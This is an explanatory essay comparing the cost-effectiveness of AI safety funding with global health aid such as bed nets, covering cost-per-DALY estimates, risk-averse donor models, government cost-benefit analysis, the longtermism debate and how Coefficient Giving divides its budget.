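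In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared AI safety with preparing for a collapse of electricity and industry. They used two models, one from Sandberg and one with inputs from a co-author, and concluded that both causes deserved more money even for the sake of the present generation alone. A related paper, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, took some of the inputs for one version of its model from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Surveying specialists brings in more opinions, but they have no record of past successes and failures at preventing extinction against which to check their estimates.

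The table converts the main figures with the same 320 billion healthy years.

| Source of the figure | Cost of one basis point | Cost per DALY, people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism headcount model | about $67 million | $2 |
| The same model after its builder's correction | at least $0.7 billion to $7 billion | at least $21 to $210 |
| Lifland's range | $100 million to $1 billion | $3 to $31 |
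| SoGive's low, middle and high medians | $100 million, $1 billion, $5.17 billion | $3, $31, $162 |
| Figure derived from Cotra's interview | $20 billion | $625 |
| Lewis's central assumptions | $100 billion | about $3,100 |

At a bar of $100 per healthy year, a donor can pay up to $3.2 billion per basis point, which is within the range of estimates. Every row passes NICE's threshold. Lewis's figures date from 2018 and those in the forum discussion from 2021 and 2022, so we can infer little from them about what an extra dollar buys in 2026.

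### Duffy's twelve scenarios

The most explicit comparison with a health charity is Laura Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, a research group in effective altruism. It models existential-risk work in general rather than AI safety specifically. Duffy asked whether such work could compete with the best charities without counting benefits in the distant future. She counted everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly the time until the grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren of someone now in their twenties have died. She assumed that population and quality of life stay near or slightly above today's levels.

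Each of her twelve scenarios is a hypothetical $100 million project, described by four numbers: the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the cut in risk if it is good, and the size of the increase if it backfires. In scenario 4, the project has a 90 percent chance of an effect and a 90 percent chance that any effect is good. A success cuts risk by 0.5 to 5 basis points per $1 billion, and a backfire raises it by 10 to 60 percent as much. On average, the project cuts risk by 1.6 basis points per $1 billion. In scenario 1, a success cuts risk by the same range, but the project has only a 20 percent chance of an effect and a 55 percent chance that any effect is good. Backfires can be as large as successes, and the average cut is about 0.15 basis points per $1 billion.

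Duffy called scenarios 10 to 12 implausible. They assume that a success removes at least 50 basis points of risk per billion dollars, which is more than even optimistic researchers usually project, and they also assume either high odds of success or a far larger cut. In the other nine scenarios, spending averts between 13 and 844 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 19 for bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation. That works out to about $1.20 to $77 per DALY in the nine scenarios and $52 for bed nets.

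Only scenario 1 is less cost-effective than bed nets. Duffy considered any difference smaller than tenfold too uncertain to rank two causes, so she treated scenarios 1 to 3 as competitive with bed nets. A project needs to remove roughly 1.5 basis points of risk per billion to be ten times as cost-effective as bed nets. Scenarios 4 and 5 are almost exactly at that threshold, and scenarios 6 to 9 are about 20 to 44 times as cost-effective.

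Much of this advantage comes from her counting future generations as well as people alive today. Eight billion people over 150 years make 1.2 trillion years of life, so a basis point is worth about 120 million DALYs instead of 32 million, and her results are close to that rate. If she had counted only people alive today, the tenfold line would be at about 6 basis points per billion, and just two of the nine scenarios would reach it. Counting generations beyond her horizon would lower the line.

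The study doesn't provide new evidence on how many basis points of risk a billion dollars removes, because Duffy based her ranges on what earlier writers considered plausible. She also listed assumptions that favour existential-risk work: every project does good on average, no project that backfires raises the risk by more than success would have lowered it, and even in the cautious scenarios $100 million has a one-in-five chance of changing the risk. In favour of bed nets, she assumed that spending on them certainly has an effect and carries little risk of harm.

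### When a project may do nothing or backfire

Scenarios 7 and 9 avert almost the same number of DALYs per dollar on average, but scenario 7 will probably cut the risk at least slightly, while scenario 9 will probably do nothing and might do harm. Many donors care about this difference, and Duffy recalculated her results for donors with several kinds of risk aversion. The first column of numbers below shows DALYs averted per $1,000. The other columns use the same scale after a penalty for risk, and they are approximate because she published them as rounded logarithms.

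| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference or doing harm (low level) | Averse to uncertain odds (higher level) | Averse to the worst outcomes (moderate level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 19 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Scenario 1: probably no effect, may well backfire | 13 | −8 | −13 | 3 |
| Scenario 4: probably works | 188 | 32 | 130 | 25 |
| Scenario 7: probably works, larger cut in risk | 844 | 100 | 630 | 130 |
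| Scenario 8: probably has an effect, may well backfire | 422 | −100 | 160 | 60 |
| Scenario 9: probably no effect, may well backfire, very large cut if it succeeds | 806 | −500 | −400 | 130 |

Some donors want their own money to make a difference and are averse to it achieving nothing or making things worse. For them, a project succeeds only if it prevents a catastrophe. Even a slight aversion of this kind makes every project with a 45 percent chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. In the table, the projects that probably work still beat bed nets by a factor of two to six. In Duffy's other model of the same attitude, bed nets come out ahead in all nine scenarios.

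A donor could instead credit projects for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened, and be wary only of projects whose odds are unclear. Existential-risk work fares much better under this approach. Scenario 7 keeps most of its value, and scenario 8 stays well ahead of bed nets. Scenarios 1, 2 and 9, which have a high chance of no effect and a high chance of backfiring, still turn negative at the higher level of aversion.

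The last kind of donor worries about how badly the world might turn out, rather than their own contribution. Duffy wrote that this attitude makes existential-risk work look better relative to other causes, but her summary table doesn't fit that description, at least for bed nets. Scenario 7 is 44 times as cost-effective as bed nets for a risk-neutral donor, but only about six times as cost-effective for this one.

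The chance that AI safety spending backfires may matter as much as the average cut in risk. Research meant to make AI safer could also make it more capable, and a badly designed law could hinder the more careful developers. The simple formula can subtract these harms from the average, but it gives them no extra weight.

### Rethink Priorities' later models

Later in 2023, Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that lets users enter their own assumptions and returns DALYs averted per $1,000. Its default settings include a non-trivial chance that AI projects increase the risk. Each run draws 150,000 random combinations of inputs, which was far too few for existential-risk projects evaluated over a long future. Because a few extreme cases account for nearly all the value, the average switched between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilized only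 after billions of draws.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among eight existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. One of them is Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. The model behind the Cross-Cause Fund evaluates these eight funds rather than hypothetical projects. It estimates their effects over six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead, and then applies different attitudes to risk.

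Under one of those attitudes, harms are multiplied by five, according to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*. Suppose a project has a 55 percent chance of cutting risk by one basis point and a 45 percent chance of raising it by 0.35 basis points. On average it cuts risk by 0.39 basis points. With harms multiplied by five, its score is −0.24, so a donor with this attitude would rather do nothing. If the chance of success were 90 percent, the score would be 0.73.

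At launch, the model combined 14 worldviews, which are sets of assumptions about ethics, risk and the future, into a single division of the money. It doesn't produce one cost per DALY for AI safety. According to Rethink Priorities staff, five of the 14 worldviews, with 30 percent of the total weight, ignore everything more than 100 years away. These five are the closest to Duffy's approach. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports that the fund has paid out more than $700,000 using this model.

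The launch version also cut the estimated value of all non-AI work by 40 percent, to allow for the chance that AI makes it irrelevant. A staff member chose that figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. Raising the cut to 90 percent would not have moved much more money to AI safety, because the votes assigned to worldviews averse to long shots would still have gone against funding it. The current version lets users set a separate multiplier for each fund.

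Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says that its assumptions about how much specific projects can reduce extinction risk are uncertain. It adds that small changes in how the total risk is divided among AI, biological and nuclear threats can shift large parts of the allocation. The organisation is less confident in its split among catastrophic-risk funds than in its other splits. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it is still preparing a detailed analysis of how much the results depend on the inputs.

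## Choices that change the answer

Two people who agree on what it costs to reduce extinction risk by one basis point can still disagree about whether to pay for it. Their answers may depend on whether they are spending a government's money or a charity's, whether they count future generations or only people alive today, how much they trust the estimate, and whether they expect AI to change how much health aid can achieve.

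### Whose money is being spent

American safety agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies that figure to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones, a Stanford economist, compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

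The $100,000 is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, so Jones built a model that accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

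Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other inputs, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Zero is the answer when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, any one of these changes would be enough:

- The initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.
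- Spending can remove at most a tenth of the risk instead of half.
- A year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable risk instead of half.

However, the recommended percentages look too high for the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000 per person. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. If all ten years of cost are included, even the first dollar spent in the baseline case returns only about 40 cents, so the best choice would be to spend nothing.

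Jones's conclusion could still be right if money reduces the risk more cheaply than he assumes. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 per American, or about $2.9 trillion. At $10 million per life, that is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by at least 8.5 basis points, which means a cost of at most about $340 billion per basis point. Lewis's central assumptions put the cost at $100 billion per basis point, and the other estimates in the previous section are lower. But those estimates are for much smaller budgets, and trillions of dollars would probably reduce the risk less per dollar.

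Lives are far cheaper to save elsewhere. GiveWell's *How we work 1 cost effectiveness* (2023) gives a cost of roughly $5,000 per life saved for its top charities, and $10 million is 2,000 times that. This is a good reason for a donor who can give anywhere to ignore the $10 million figure. It is a weaker argument against a government using the figure, which describes what Americans would give up for their own safety. If the argument ruled out AI safety spending by the American government, it would also rule out most American road safety spending.

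A government protecting its citizens asks whether they would rather have the extra safety or the money, while a donor choosing among causes asks where the money would do the most good. These questions can lead to very different spending limits for the same project. The United States could pay up to $340 billion to remove a basis point of risk, counting only its own 340 million people. A donor with a threshold of $100 per healthy year could pay at most $3.2 billion, even counting everyone in the world. The government should therefore fund a project that removes a basis point for $50 billion, but the donor should not.

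The 2,000-fold gap also wouldn't last at the scale of a government budget. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly ten times what Open Philanthropy estimated it would cost to prevent every death of a child under five.

### Who counts

Jones's baseline counts only people alive today. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Its estimates of the number of future lives include about 10^14 (100 trillion) if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and 10^45 if humanity spreads across the Milky Way and digital minds count as people.

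The largest of these futures dominates an expected value calculation. A 0.01 percent chance that biological humans settle the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, so the probabilities of the smaller futures hardly matter. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of expected lives is at least 10^24. They acknowledge that their argument may depend on taking very small probabilities at face value.

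The essay *Against longtermism* quotes the AI figures from an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would cut existential risk from AI by 0.001 percent (0.1 basis points), and that there will be a quadrillion (10^15) future people. On those assumptions, $10,000 does as much good as saving 100,000 lives, or ten cents per life. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the same grants cost $12,500 per life. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bed nets at about $4,000. Per life, the AI grants therefore cost 40,000 times less than bed nets if future people count, but about three times more if only people alive today do.

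The philosopher David Thorstad replies that these huge populations exist only if humanity also survives every later century, and safety work done now may do nothing about later risks. Suppose that 10 billion people live in each century and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century's danger, the expected number of lives is

10 billion × (1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …) = 10 billion ÷ r

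If the risk r is 20 percent per century, the expected future is 50 billion lives, or five centuries' worth. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Multiplying that by the expected future lives cancels r and gives an expected gain of f × 10 billion lives. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of lives, however long the Earth stays habitable.

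Thorstad argues that preventing extinction has less expected benefit if the risk is high and stays high, because humanity will probably not last long anyway, although people usually cite a high risk as a reason to spend more on prevention.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 0.1 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | $12,500 |
| All generations, with a 20 percent risk every century | 50 billion | $2,000 |
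| All generations, with a 1 percent risk every century | 1 trillion | $100 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's earlier assumption | 10^15 | $0.10 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's later minimum | 10^24 | one ten-billionth of a dollar |

The usual answer to Thorstad is that the present is a "time of perils" and that the risk will later fall to almost nothing. One possible reason, from work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that Jones cites, is that humanity is already advanced enough to endanger itself but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. To reach even 10^14 expected lives with 10 billion people per century, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 per century. Toby Ord, whose estimates of existential risk are widely cited, puts the risk from nuclear war alone at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. Counting future generations still favours AI safety in Thorstad's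 model, but by a factor of two at a 20 percent risk per century, rather than 40,000.

Governments may not need to settle this dispute. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only what present citizens would pay for their own safety. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

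Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17 percent chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. The average American's chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade is then about 1 percent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley argue that many ways of reducing this risk would pass a cost-benefit test, and that governments applying the test would cut existential risk by almost as much as strongly longtermist governments would. Longtermists could also persuade voters to pay for additional measures that mainly help future people, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover.

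The 1 percent figure is less reliable than the arithmetic makes it look. More than half of it comes from Ord's estimate of AI risk, which is a personal judgement, and Shulman and Thornley note that most of the danger from AI and pandemics may come after this decade. Their argument also applies only to governments, so a donor who counts only people alive today still has to compare AI safety with bed nets.

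### How far to trust the numbers

Estimates for malaria programmes start from trials that measure how many people fall ill or die with and without the programme. GiveWell then has to make judgements, such as whether the programme works as well in practice as it did in the trial. Even with that evidence, GiveWell warns readers not to take its estimates literally. It uses them mainly to find large differences and to decide whether a programme is above its cost-effectiveness bar, not to rank the programmes above that bar.

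AI safety estimates are not based on trials. Those in the previous section ranged from $2 to about $3,100 per DALY, whereas GiveWell's and Coefficient Giving's estimates for Coefficient's own health grants differed by about a factor of three.

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. Michael Dickens, who writes about charity evaluation, answered that nobody could produce such estimates with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said a rough version would need made-up inputs that readers would disagree about, and that changing those inputs would greatly change the results.

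Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient and used to work at GiveWell, gave further reasons. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may become much less useful after an election. One malaria study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. There are also fewer small and medium-sized donors who would use the estimates.

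Some obstacles to publishing cost-effectiveness estimates are social. A staff member at Manifund, a platform for funding projects, pointed out that AI safety is a small field where people hear about each other's work by word of mouth. Publishing criticism of colleagues takes a thick skin, and large funders gain little from releasing their analyses. The lack of public estimates therefore doesn't prove that nobody makes them. Longview Philanthropy, for example, uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. By April 2026, Manifund had published one analysis, of AI safety YouTube channels, and had no others planned.

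Uncertainty also tends to make the best-looking projects look better than they are. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, calls this the optimizer's curse. People look most closely at the options with the highest estimates, and those are more likely to be overestimates. Suppose the true value of projects typically varies by a factor of ten, estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, and both the values and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A project that looks 100 times as good as the average is then probably about 70 times as good. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, it is probably only 10 times as good. AI safety estimates are less certain than malaria estimates, so they need a larger discount, but the right discount depends on how good a typical AI safety project is, which is also unknown.

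Dickens still thinks people should make more rough estimates. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defends them, arguing that numbers make trade-offs and reasoning clearer. Its example is a $350,000 grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff guessed the chances that regulators would approve the scanner, use it and succeed in reducing lead in paint. Multiplying these guesses gave an expected gain of about 23,000 healthy years, at roughly $15 each.

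Health funders who use this kind of calculation also act on guesses, as AI safety funders do. But Coefficient will see whether regulators adopt the scanner, and can then tell which of its guesses were wrong. If an AI safety grant reduces extinction risk by a hundredth of a basis point, nobody will observe the difference. Funders can check intermediate results, such as whether a company adopted a safety method, but not how much each result reduced the risk.

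Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested publishing estimates of the effect of an extra million dollars, given the assumptions of a stated worldview. Readers who reject the assumptions could still accept the arithmetic.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving doesn't apply its limit of $100 per healthy year to AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*, from 2025, describes a separate system for catastrophic risks, in which staff rank grants in five tiers. The system dates from a review after the fall in technology shares in 2022. According to Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They then worked out how far down the list the budget would reach, and decided to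 fund everything in the top four tiers and some grants in the fifth. Roughly 55 percent of the earlier spending would have met this standard.

The budget was based on an assumption that this work would receive 30 to 50 percent of Open Philanthropy's money. Karnofsky wrote that it would be better in theory to estimate each grant's value per dollar, perhaps through its effect on existential risk. But none of the attempts he had seen produced recommendations he trusted enough to follow over informal judgement. The resulting bar does not specify a cost per DALY.

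*Worldview Diversification* explains why Coefficient Giving splits its money between causes. Coefficient divides the money among several worldviews, including global health and catastrophic risks, according to how credible it finds each one. It doubts that a common unit, such as the value of saving a life today, could measure them all. It accepts that dividing money this way will not do the most good possible by any single standard.

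In practice the separation is incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes trying to make the last dollar do equal good within causes and "sometimes across" them, which requires some comparison between AI and health. Coefficient has not published an exchange rate between the two.

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* criticises fixed budgets for each cause because they imply inconsistent values. When Coefficient doubled its limit per healthy year in July 2026, for example, the last $1 million of its health budget went from buying about 20,000 healthy years to about 10,000. If its standard for AI grants had stayed the same, the amount of AI risk reduction it treats as equal to one healthy year would have doubled without any change in its moral views. A funder with inconsistent values could do better by both standards by moving money between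 causes at the right times. The essay concedes that finding those opportunities would require better estimates and comparisons across causes.

Funding has recently grown for both AI safety and global health. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for AI safety and related work in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and a total on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. Staff time is the main limit on Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grants, whereas funding GiveWell's recommendations takes little of it. The similar totals therefore don't mean that Coefficient considers the two equally cost-effective, and an extra dollar for bed nets may take nothing away from AI safety.

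### When AI changes the value of health aid

The comparison so far has left out how health aid and AI safety affect each other. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave progress in AI as a secondary reason to spend its health money sooner. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid, so a dollar saved for later would do less good than a dollar spent now. If AI kills everyone, money saved for later will help no one.

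This argument is about when to give, and it doesn't favour health over AI safety. The same forecasts make safety work more urgent, and Coefficient Giving cites them as a reason to make AI grants faster. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its head of global health, Otis Reid, also disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

AI probably has little effect on the value of health programmes that work quickly. Suppose saving a young child normally adds 84 years of life, and there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone in 20 years. The expected gain falls to about 78 years. The gain could also rise if AI leads to better medicine. Research that will take 15 years to produce a vaccine could lose more of its value, because AI might make it unnecessary before it finishes.

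Some grants belong to both causes. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient for $10 million to $30 million of work on how advances in AI could improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call funds research, policy work and similar efforts rather than new AI tools. The money comes from the health side, but its value depends heavily on AI's effects.

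Coefficient's health bar also depends partly on AI, because its chief executive predicts in a letter that the AI boom will bring a surge of new philanthropy. If AI companies lost much of their value, Coefficient might return to its old bar of $50 per DALY averted. An AI safety project that averts a DALY for $80 would then go from more cost-effective than Coefficient's marginal health grant to less.
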